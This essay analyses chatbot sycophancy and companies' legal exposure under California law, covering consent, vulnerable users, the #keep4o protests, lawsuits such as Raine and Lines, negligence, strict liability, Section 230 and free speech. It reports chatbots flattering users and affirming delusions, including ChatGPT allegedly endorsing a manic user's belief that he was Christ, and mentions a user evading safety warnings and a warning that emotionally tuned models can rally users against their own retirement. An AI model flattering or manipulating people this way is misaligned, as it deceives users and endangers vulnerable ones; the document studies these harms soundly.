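By mid-2025, OpenAI had far more evidence of the risk. Four of its researchers co-wrote the paper on the trial by Fang and colleagues, which appeared in March and cited earlier findings that chatbots tend to echo users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. The troubling emails from users arrived the same month, and the company's post about impulsive actions and mental health followed in May. In June the New York Times published Torres's story. From then on, any chatbot company that followed the news could foresee that flattery might feed a delusion, even if it couldn't say how often.

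Since then the warnings have become hard to miss. OpenAI has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. According to Moore and colleagues, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A company that releases a flattering chatbot today can still deny that it caused a particular user's breakdown, and it may win on that point. But it can't credibly claim that it didn't foresee a manic user asking for approval, because researchers now design tests around such users.

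## The user's choice, vulnerability and misuse

Even a company that foresaw the harm can point out that the user wanted the flattery. The woman with the business plan asked for approval every night and got it. Nobody made her open the chat or hand in her notice. Set out in full, the company's argument is:

1. She wanted approval of her plan and asked for it.
2. The chatbot gave her what she wanted.
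3. She was an adult, able to choose what to ask for and what to do with the answer.
4. Nobody wrongs a competent adult by giving her what she freely asks for.
5. So the company did not wrong her.

The fourth line is the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no wrong. Under it, a boxer can't sue over a fair punch. Anyone who rejects the maxim altogether has to explain who else should decide what adults may ask for, so the first three lines are better places to look for a mistake.

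### What the user wanted

A user who asks "Is my plan good?" usually hopes to hear yes, but only if the plan is good. The woman may want comfort at eleven at night and also want, when she thinks about it calmly, to hear the truth before she spends her savings. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between what people want and which of their desires they want to act on. A smoker, for example, can crave a cigarette and wish the craving had no power over him. Similarly, the woman can crave praise without wanting that craving to decide what happens to her job.

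Approval also loses most of its value if it was guaranteed. If she learned that the chatbot calls every plan brilliant, she would lose most of the comfort, so the second line is weaker than it seems.

Some people want unconditional praise, such as a singer about to go on stage. If a user writes "just cheer me up, I'm seeing my accountant tomorrow", she has asked for comfort, and a company does her no wrong by providing it. But the comfort can still change what she believes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more certain that they had been in the right, though none of them had asked for that.

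### Whether consent holds

A patient who agrees to an operation without hearing about its main risk hasn't agreed to run that risk. The woman could consent to flattery only if she knew that training had rewarded praise and that a bad plan would probably have received the same reply. A general notice that AI can make mistakes might lead her to ask again, but it doesn't tell her that the chatbot tends to overpraise, so she wouldn't know to discount the praise.

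From May 2025, users who had read OpenAI's posts about sycophancy knew that its chatbot tended to be too agreeable. That publicity made later flattery harder to excuse, but it also made users' consent somewhat better informed. Their consent still doesn't fully clear the company of responsibility, because in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, moderate flattery misled some simulated users who had been warned.

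A chatbot that praises its users can also make them want more praise. Researchers found that sycophantic chatbots made dealing with other people feel like more of an effort, so after a month the woman may want the chatbot's praise more than she did at the start. If the company argued in its defence that she wanted the praise, it would be relying on a wish it had helped to create.

This argument needs a limit, since friends and novels shape people's wishes too. One test, close to a proposal by the philosopher John Christman, is whether a user would still stand by her wish after learning how she came to have it. Someone who learned to love opera from an aunt will usually pass. Someone who learns that she wants nightly praise because a chatbot was trained to earn thumbs-up clicks may be annoyed or may not mind, and the company can't assume that every user would be fine with it.

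Illness affects the third line. A diagnosis doesn't make someone incompetent. The law presumes adults can make their own decisions, and most people with bipolar disorder do so most of the time. But during a manic episode, the craving for approval may itself be a symptom. Some people with the disorder write instructions while they are well, asking relatives and doctors to discount what they say they want during an episode. They have told others which of their conflicting wishes to treat as their own. In the version of the woman's story where she is manic, she has also told the chatbot she is ill, so the company can't simply assume she was choosing freely.

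### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people knew about GPT-4o's reputation for flattery and wanted it anyway. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored it within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and some did both. One user had built a creative business around it and lost it without notice. Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Many objected mainly to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

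*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from both protests, in 38 languages. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. A post could count under two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
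| Users' rights, including choice and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Practical help and a shared history | 11.4% |

The posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account, so they reflect the views of committed campaigners rather than the average customer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one the campaigners were defending, sorted the posts.

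*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as a grief reaction driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But grieving users can still have valid reasons to object. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a collection of Japanese and English comments, one user who had cried all morning made the reasonable request to have the choice back. Another made an ordinary product complaint, that the new version contradicted itself.

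These users give the company good evidence that adults can know a model's faults and still value it, but weaker evidence that people want false praise. None of Wu's headings is about wanting flattery, though "style" may include some, and a chatbot can be warm without taking the user's side. The campaigners also can't consent for anyone else. Someone whose delusions GPT-4o had fed was unlikely to join a campaign to save it, and the woman in her manic episode never agreed to the risk that other users accepted.

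### Misuse, terms of use and assumed risk

AI companies have several defences in court, and OpenAI used some of them on 25 November 2025 in its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it.

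OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company further accused him of repeatedly disguising his intentions to get past the warnings.

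The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), he said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, even faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

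In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, which makes it the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can at most reduce the damages the maker pays. The chatbot's 100 referrals to help may support OpenAI's argument that it took care, or that the chatbot didn't cause the death, but a company whose chatbot makes such referrals has evidently foreseen that suicidal users will talk to it. The alleged disguise is a better argument for OpenAI, because software can only respond to what people tell it, but it is also foreseeable that users will invent harmless reasons for their questions.

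The woman with the business plan didn't misuse anything. People ask general-purpose chatbots about business plans all the time, and companies encourage them to.

Terms of use are a contract that can waive some claims. California courts often enforce waivers of ordinary negligence for activities like skydiving, but not for fraud, deliberate injury or, in general, gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's supreme court also refused to enforce a hospital's waiver, because patients needed the service and couldn't bargain over the terms. Manufacturers usually can't use a contract to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers either. A sentence telling the woman not to rely on the chatbot alone is closer to a warning than a waiver, and it is a weak warning if she clicked past it once and then read "brilliant" thirty times.

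Assumption of risk is the legal version of *volenti*. In some activities, mainly sports, a defendant has no duty to remove dangers that are part of the activity, such as falling on a ski slope. Sycophancy doesn't seem to be an essential part of talking to a chatbot, since the best model Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested almost never agreed inappropriately. Outside such activities, a user who knew about the danger and went ahead may share the blame, but California courts don't treat this as a complete defence.

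### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, a court gives each side a percentage of the blame and reduces the damages by the plaintiff's share. Say that the woman proves a loss of $1,000,000, the law allows her to recover it, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on her:

$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.30) = $700,000

These figures are invented. California applies the rule however large her share of the fault is, so at 90% she would still recover $100,000. In many other states she would recover nothing once her share passed half, and a few states bar claims by anyone even slightly at fault.

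Asking for praise shouldn't count as fault, because hoping for good news isn't careless. But a jury could blame her for acting on the praise without checking the rent, or for ignoring a friend who told her to keep her job. It would have less reason to blame her if she were manic, though courts disagree about how much to allow for mental illness when they judge whether a plaintiff was careful enough. Many courts refuse to count self-harm against someone whom the defendant had a duty to protect from it.

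A defendant can also gain by blaming people who aren't in court. Suppose the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the woman, 50% to the company and 20% to a careless business partner. Suppose also that she is awarded $600,000 for financial loss and $400,000 for suffering, before any reduction for fault. In a California negligence case, she can collect from the company all of the financial loss except her own 30%, or $420,000. For suffering, the company owes only its own 50%, or $200,000. It pays $620,000 instead of the $700,000 it would owe if the jury had assigned it the partner's share as well, and it can try to recover part of the financial damages from the partner.

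### Vulnerable users and disclosed illness

Lawyers say that a wrongdoer takes the victim as found, which means that a driver who carelessly knocks down a man with brittle bones has to pay for his fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

The rule determines how much a careless defendant pays, not whether the defendant was careless. A company might not be careless if flattery could hurt only people with a rare condition that nobody had reason to expect. But the woman lost her savings even in the version where she was healthy, and a company with hundreds of millions of customers should expect some of them to be manic.

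Once a user discloses an illness, the company has evidence that this particular person may be vulnerable, beyond knowing that some of its users are. A reasonable adviser whose client says "I'm in a manic episode" will treat the client's plan to resign differently and give less weight to their insistence that all is well. Disclosure doesn't prove that the chatbot's replies caused the harm, and a company can say that no employee read the message. That excuse is weaker if the software stored and used the information.

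Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and told ChatGPT about it and his medication that autumn. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature saved these details and that GPT-4o used them to create intimacy. In March 2025, during a manic episode, he wrote that he believed he was Jesus Christ but was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". The chatbot allegedly described a possible "divine calling" and told him that doubt was part of the journey. Later that month, after it had allegedly posed as God and encouraged him, he attempted suicide but survived. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), six months passed before he felt ready to read the logs.

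If the logs are as Lines's lawyers describe them, he asked more than once whether any of it was real and at one point accused the chatbot of manipulating him, which fits badly with the argument that he got what he asked for. Futurism reports a similar claim from a user named Jacquez, whose suit alleges that ChatGPT kept affirming his delusions after he told it about his inpatient treatment. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) summarises OpenAI's response to Lines, which is that its models encourage users to seek real-world help.

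Some of the evidence in the complaint is weaker than it looks. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but the company was describing the April update, which it released about four weeks after the suicide attempt. They also cite OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania as proof of what the company knew, but it didn't publish that estimate until October 2025. They put the number at 800,000 a week, though OpenAI's figures imply about 560,000. The claim about memory is more promising, because a system that can recall a diagnosis to sound like a close friend could also use it to be more careful. His lawyers still have to prove their separate claim that OpenAI used the diagnosis in order to keep him engaged.

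In Tech Justice Law's press release *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*, his lawyers call this the first complaint against OpenAI to detail the risks to disabled people. They allege that the company denied him "full and equal advantages, privileges, and services" because of his disability by offering everyone the same product without modification or warning. But none of the suit's seven counts is for disability discrimination. The quoted wording resembles California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires proof of intentional discrimination unless the conduct also violates the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. In 2022 a California appeal court held that the federal act doesn't cover a purely online business. A discrimination count would therefore have faced serious obstacles, while the same facts can support the negligence claims without proof of intent.

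### Minors

Adam Raine was 16, so the argument about competent adults doesn't apply to him. In California a minor can cancel most contracts, which weakens any defence based on terms of use. Courts also compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, so a jury should judge a teenager less harshly than an adult who did the same thing.

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Any company with teenage customers can expect some of them to ignore such a rule and try to get around filters. Legislators have started to write their own age rules.

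A minor's choices still deserve some weight. A 17-year-old can sensibly ask a chatbot how to apologise to a friend, and one with a violent father may have good reason to hide the conversation from a parent. A minor's consent to flattery is a poor excuse for the company, but the user's age doesn't justify refusing to talk to teenagers about anything painful.

### Whether protecting a few treats everyone as fragile

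One #keep4o user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent yanking the plate away". The complaint deserves an answer, because most people who ask a chatbot for encouragement aren't ill, and a company worried about the few who are may end up treating everyone like a patient.

False alarms are a reason not to lock every conversation that a detector flags for psychosis or mania. Suppose that 700 of a million users (0.07%, OpenAI's rate) are in a psychotic or manic state, and that a detector, with error rates invented for this example, catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 560 people who are ill and 19,986 who aren't, or about 36 false alarms for each correct one. If the company locked every flagged conversation, it would insult a great many people and cut some of them off from help.

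If a flagged user instead gets a candid reply, a false alarm does little harm. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and the woman can still resign in the morning after being told that her rent figure is off by half. Flattering her is arguably more condescending, since it treats her as unable to cope with a problem in her own budget. A company that makes its chatbot candid with everyone also doesn't need to work out which users are ill.

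John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, discussed a man about to cross an unsafe bridge in *On Liberty* (1859). If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. By this standard, a chatbot should warn the healthy woman and let her decide. In the manic version, her own message suggests that Mill's exception applies, and urging her to wait a week and call her doctor would interfere with her much less than pulling her off a bridge.

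The exception should depend on what someone says is happening now rather than on a diagnosis. Lines used ChatGPT for meal plans and weightlifting before his crisis, and if the company had shut him out for mentioning bipolar disorder, he could fairly have complained of unequal treatment. His lawyers argue that basic safeguards would have protected all users, disabled or not. That is plausible for candour and warnings. It is less plausible for the automatic shutdowns they also request for conversations about self-harm, because these could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to.

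A healthy adult who knowingly wants a chatbot to encourage them uncritically, and who has an accountant for serious questions, has a fair complaint if a company removes that option because people in a manic episode would choose it too. A warm chatbot that still raises practical concerns such as rent would give most of these adults nearly everything they wanted, but the company would be limiting the choice of the rest to protect other people.

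## Which legal claims require proof of intent

A court would decide whether the woman had proved the elements of a particular claim, meaning the facts the law requires for it, not whether the company should have limited anyone's choices. Only some claims require proof of intent, so the company's reply that nobody meant to mislead her can defeat one claim but be irrelevant to another.

Many of the private suits against OpenAI are pending in California, so the table applies that state's law to her case.

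| Claim | What she must prove about the company's state of mind | Main obstacle for her |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | It knew the statement was false or didn't care, and meant her to rely on it | Nobody at the company had a view of her plan |
| Negligent misrepresentation | It had no reasonable grounds for the statement, and meant her to rely on it | "Brilliant" is an opinion |
| Deceptive-practice statutes | Usually nothing | She can recover fees, but probably not her savings |
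| Negligence | Nothing, but its conduct must have been careless | The company may have no duty to protect her from purely financial loss |
| Strict liability for a design defect | Nothing | The chatbot may not be a product, and her loss was financial |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Nothing, but the risk must have been knowable at the time | The same |

The claims that require the least proof of fault mostly cover injuries, while claims for lost savings require more. In the version of the example where the woman is healthy, she has lost only money, so the company's state of mind matters more than it would if a family sued over a death.

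### Fraud and negligent misrepresentation

To prove fraud, the woman must show that the company made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and intended her to rely on it. She must also show that she reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Lawyers call this knowledge or indifference "scienter."

A chatbot that praises every plan does so whether or not the praise is true, which resembles scienter, the mental state required for fraud. But courts look for scienter in people, and nobody at the company had formed an opinion about the user's plan. California courts also generally expect anyone who accuses a corporation of fraud to name the people who made the false statements and explain their authority to speak for it. A user can show from the chat log what the chatbot said and when, but has no person to name. Ayres and Balkin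 propose letting courts presume that the program had the necessary intent, but this is not current law.

She would have a better chance if the company's staff had misled her. Suppose its marketers advertised the chatbot as a candid business adviser after reading test results that showed the opposite. She could then name the speakers, quote a false statement of fact and prove what they knew. She could also accuse the company of concealing the flattery, but she would have to show that it kept quiet in order to deceive her. That would be hard to argue about conversations that took place after OpenAI published posts about sycophancy in the spring of 2025.

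Negligent misrepresentation requires proof that the speaker had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement, which is easier to prove than scienter. If a chatbot told a user that her plan was brilliant, nobody at the company had grounds for saying so, because nobody there had looked at it. But she must still prove that the company intended her to rely on the chatbot's answer. On that question, the company would cite its terms of use, and she would cite any advertising that presented the chatbot as a source of advice.

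Her other difficulty is that the statement normally has to be one of fact. "Your rent figure is realistic" qualifies, but "your plan is brilliant" is an opinion. California courts make an exception for speakers who claim special expertise, such as an engineer who gives an opinion on whether soil can support a building. The exception may cover a company that promotes its chatbot's expert-level knowledge of business. This is probably her best claim in the healthy version, because it covers financial loss and doesn't require anyone to have known that the plan was bad.

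### Deceptive-practice statutes

Under most American consumer-protection statutes, a business acts unlawfully if its conduct is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Intent usually doesn't matter. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, applies this kind of test, as do courts under California's Unfair Competition Law. Like the definition of functional deception, the test depends on the effect a practice tends to have.

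The woman could challenge the chatbot's praise or the company's advertising. The advertising is easier to challenge, because a court can compare a claim such as "reliable" with the company's test results without deciding whether her plan was good. Her condition would usually not matter, because courts consider how a reasonable consumer would understand an advertisement unless the business aimed it at a vulnerable group.

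She wouldn't recover much. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff can get back money the business took from her and ask for an order stopping the practice, but can't get damages. The company took her subscription fees, but her savings went to a landlord and suppliers. Another California statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, allows damages, but it covers purchases for personal, family or household purposes, and the company would argue that planning a business isn't one of them.

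State governments can use statutes against deceptive conduct more effectively than customers can, because they can seek penalties and usually don't have to prove that a particular customer relied on a misleading claim. The size of the penalty may depend on the company's state of mind. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but it defines a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A court could therefore impose the penalty on a company that was only careless.

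### Negligence and the duty of care

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Californians owe one another reasonable care by default, and courts use a list of factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) to decide whether to make an exception. James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked tap handle broke and badly cut his hand. She knew about the crack but hadn't warned him. The California Supreme Court held that her duty didn't depend on whether the law classed him as a guest, a customer or a trespasser, and considered broader reasons for and against a duty.

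| Rowland factor | Application to companies whose chatbots flatter users |
|---|---|
| Foreseeability of the harm | Bad decisions were foreseeable by 2024, and worsened delusions by mid-2025 |
| Certainty that the plaintiff suffered harm | Lost savings are easy to document; a worsened illness is harder |
| Closeness of the conduct to the harm | The user's own decision often comes between them |
| Moral blame | Greater if the company knew about the flattery and kept it because it was popular |
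| Preventing future harm | A duty would give companies a reason to test for flattery |
| Burden on the company and the community | Tests are affordable, but fear of liability could make chatbots useless for personal conversations |
| Insurance | The cost of cover for a new kind of risk is hard to predict |

Courts apply these factors to a category of conduct, not to the details of one case. A judge would therefore consider whether companies that offer general-purpose chatbots should take care that their chatbots don't flatter users into harm. A jury would then decide whether the company being sued was careful enough. The factors favour a duty at least where flattery threatens someone's life or health, since the danger is foreseeable and companies can reduce it.

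The company's best precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering informal support. A chatbot isn't a therapist either, and many people use one for informal support.

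But the families suing OpenAI allege that its chatbot made things worse as well as failing to help. Under California law, a defendant who merely fails to protect someone usually owes a duty only if they have a special relationship, whereas one who creates or increases a danger owes ordinary care. A chatbot that doesn't tell the manic woman to see a doctor resembles the pastors in *Nally*, but one that urges her to resign has added to the danger. In a suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI also disputes that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, though that case concerns harm to other people.

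The healthy woman faces a different problem, because Californians generally have no duty to protect one another from purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove away their customers, even though the loss was foreseeable. Professional advisers are an exception. If she had hired an accountant who carelessly approved her budget, the accountant would owe her compensation, because she hired the accountant to protect her from that loss. She would have to persuade a court that the chatbot company took on a similar role.

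In the manic version, she might also claim for the worsening of her illness. California courts are cautious about claims for distress caused by carelessness when there is no physical injury. They usually require the defendant to have taken on some responsibility for the plaintiff's emotional condition or to have breached another duty to her. A company that offers its chatbot for emotional support is more exposed to such a claim than one that sells a spreadsheet assistant.

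### Strict liability and California's two design tests

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker was careless. She must show that the product was defective when it left the maker, that she used it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that the defect was a substantial factor in her injury. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, as opposed to a fault in one copy.

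California's tests for a design defect come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Falling timber injured Ray Barker, a building worker, as he scrambled away from a loader that had become unstable on sloping ground. The state's supreme court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

- Under the consumer expectations test, the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
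- Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, and the maker then fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The risk-benefit test is unusual in putting the burden of proof on the maker, who loses if the evidence about risks and benefits is evenly balanced. In a negligence case, the defendant would win. The jury can also use hindsight, so a company can lose even if its engineers made a reasonable decision based on what they knew at the time.

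A jury may think that nobody expects a product sold as an intelligent assistant to call every plan brilliant, or to agree with a man who writes that he may be delusional. The company would reply that ordinary users know chatbots make mistakes. It would also cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where users' everyday experience lets them judge the design without expert help. Most people can recognise flattery but have no everyday experience of reward signals, so a judge may let the jury apply only the risk-benefit test.

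Under that test, the jury weighs how serious and likely the danger is against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a large gap between the best and worst models, which is evidence that a less sycophantic design was feasible, at least once the better models existed. The company could respond that suppressing agreement can make a model too discouraging or lead it to reject correct answers. OpenAI could also cite the gains in maths, science and coding that led it to keep a sycophantic version. Those gains should count in favour of the sycophantic design only if OpenAI couldn't have achieved them without it.

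A product with an acceptable design can still lack a proper warning. To hold the maker strictly liable for failing to warn, the plaintiff must prove that it knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The danger must also be substantial, ordinary users must be unlikely to recognise it, and the lack of an adequate warning must have helped cause the injury. If the woman had already ignored a friend's advice to keep her job, the company would argue that she would have ignored a warning too.

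The healthy woman is unlikely to recover her savings through strict liability, because California courts have excluded purely financial loss from it since the 1960s. A court may also hesitate to treat a worsened mental illness as a covered injury. Strict liability therefore helps bereaved families and people with physical injuries much more than it helps her.

### Claims and damages that depend on knowledge or intent

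Plaintiffs have also made claims that depend on what someone knew or wanted. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. One of her claims was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct and either intent to cause severe distress or reckless disregard of the likelihood of causing it. Futurism reports that Judge Anne Conway dismissed that claim in May 2025 but allowed most of the case to continue.

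Garcia also sued Google for helping Character Technologies. Someone who helps another person commit a wrong is usually liable only if they knew about it. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law write that the judge found she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant assistance and had "actual knowledge" of the harms inherent in the product. That means the accusation was detailed enough to go forward, but Garcia would still have had to prove it.

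A negligence claim can also require proof of intent when it relies on a criminal statute. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court presumes that someone who broke a safety law was careless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four such claims among the eight suits in the original request for coordination. The plaintiffs' motion cites California's statutes on involuntary manslaughter and on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. A plaintiff who relies on the suicide statute has to prove intent because the statute requires a deliberate act. The same plaintiffs can also allege ordinary negligence, which doesn't require proof of intent.

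To win punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with conscious disregard for other people's safety. Against a corporation, the plaintiff must generally show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved of what happened. Internal messages about what executives knew of the April 2025 update could therefore affect how much OpenAI pays, even where the plaintiff doesn't need them to establish liability.

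### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. If ChatGPT is a service, plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI was careless. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings.

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to call software a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. OpenAI can also cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court in California held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable because product liability law doesn't cover ideas and expression. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools. The judges distinguished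 the charts from the encyclopedia and suggested that faulty software might be more like the charts.

In the Garcia case, Judge Conway treated the Character.ai app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions within it. Flattery is hard to classify under this distinction. The woman acted on a sentence about her plan, and that sentence is an expression. But she complains that the system produces the same sentence for good and bad plans, and engineers can measure and correct that without regard to any particular plan.

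The reasons for strict liability also apply fairly well. A company distributes the same model to millions of people, controls its design and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers, who can't inspect the model themselves. But a chatbot writes a different answer for each user, much as a human adviser would, and people generally have to prove that an adviser was careless. The labels in the pleadings do little to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service. In the amended complaint for Allan Brooks, Tech Justice Law (2025) calls ChatGPT-4o a "defective product" and ChatGPT Plus a "subscription service" in the same sentence.

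*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, concludes that it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models. Conway's ruling helps plaintiffs but doesn't bind California's courts, and a judge there could reasonably treat the training and safety systems as a product and individual answers as speech.

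### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop.

A chatbot company can argue that its model assembles text from patterns in other people's writing and responds to the user's words. The argument is somewhat stronger for flattery than for other output. If a user writes that God has chosen him and the chatbot agrees, the belief came from him, and the company can say its software merely passed his own information back.

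But the plaintiff is suing over the chatbot's endorsement, which no user wrote. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses Section 230 protection for content when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Here, the company's model called the woman's plan "brilliant". At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230, though his remark was not a ruling.

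The same federal appeals court allowed a design claim to proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of boys who died in a speeding car blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. The court held that Section 230 didn't apply because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of the feature, not as the publisher of anyone's messages. A plaintiff who sues a company for rewarding a chatbot's agreement with users during training can make the same argument. Plaintiffs have the better case on Section 230, but the lawyers in the coordinated California cases noted in a November 2025 motion that there was little appellate authority on chatbot harms of any kind.

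### How free speech brings intent back

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures, because an order to pay damages for speech can silence people as effectively as a ban. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, carelessness may not be enough to make the company liable.

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating illegal conduct only if the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. "Directed to" means the speaker must intend the result. A California appeal court applied similar reasoning to suicide in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). The parents of a 19-year-old blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's death, and the court rejected their claim because Osbourne hadn't intended his music to cause an imminent suicide. If courts treat ChatGPT's replies like song lyrics, a family that can prove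 only negligence will lose.

Plaintiffs can cite a California precedent of their own, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. The state's supreme court held the station liable for negligence and rejected its free-speech defence. The broadcasters had urged listeners to act at once in a way that was foreseeably dangerous, though they hadn't wanted anyone to die.

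A chatbot that tells a manic woman to resign tomorrow is more like the radio station than the singer, because it is answering one person about a decision she is making now. Osbourne recorded his songs years earlier for the general public. A chatbot that discusses gloomy philosophy with an unhappy teenager is closer to the singer, at least until the teenager mentions suicide. Courts would have reason to protect such discussions, because many people read about death without being in danger.

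In the Garcia case, Judge Conway considered whether the chatbot's output was speech at all. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was protected, but she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway refused to certify an appeal in July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

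A company that defends itself by saying nobody chose the chatbot's words weakens any claim that those words are its own speech. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) recounts that OpenAI, in an unrelated Georgia defamation case, described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" that helps users write their own content. That description supports a defense against responsibility for a false statement, but it undercuts a claim to an author's constitutional rights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), suggesting that handing decisions about content to an AI might weaken their connection to any human being's right to speak.

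The company could answer that its developers made expressive choices when they selected training examples and wrote rules for the model's tone, just as an editor shapes a magazine without writing every article. This argument is reasonable, and close to Hilbert's claim that human intentions are present throughout the system. But the more control a company claims over what its chatbot expresses, the harder it is to argue that the flattery was an accident for which nobody is responsible. Claiming that control also weakens any defence under Section 230, which protects a service only from liability for someone else's information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and so fell outside Section 230.

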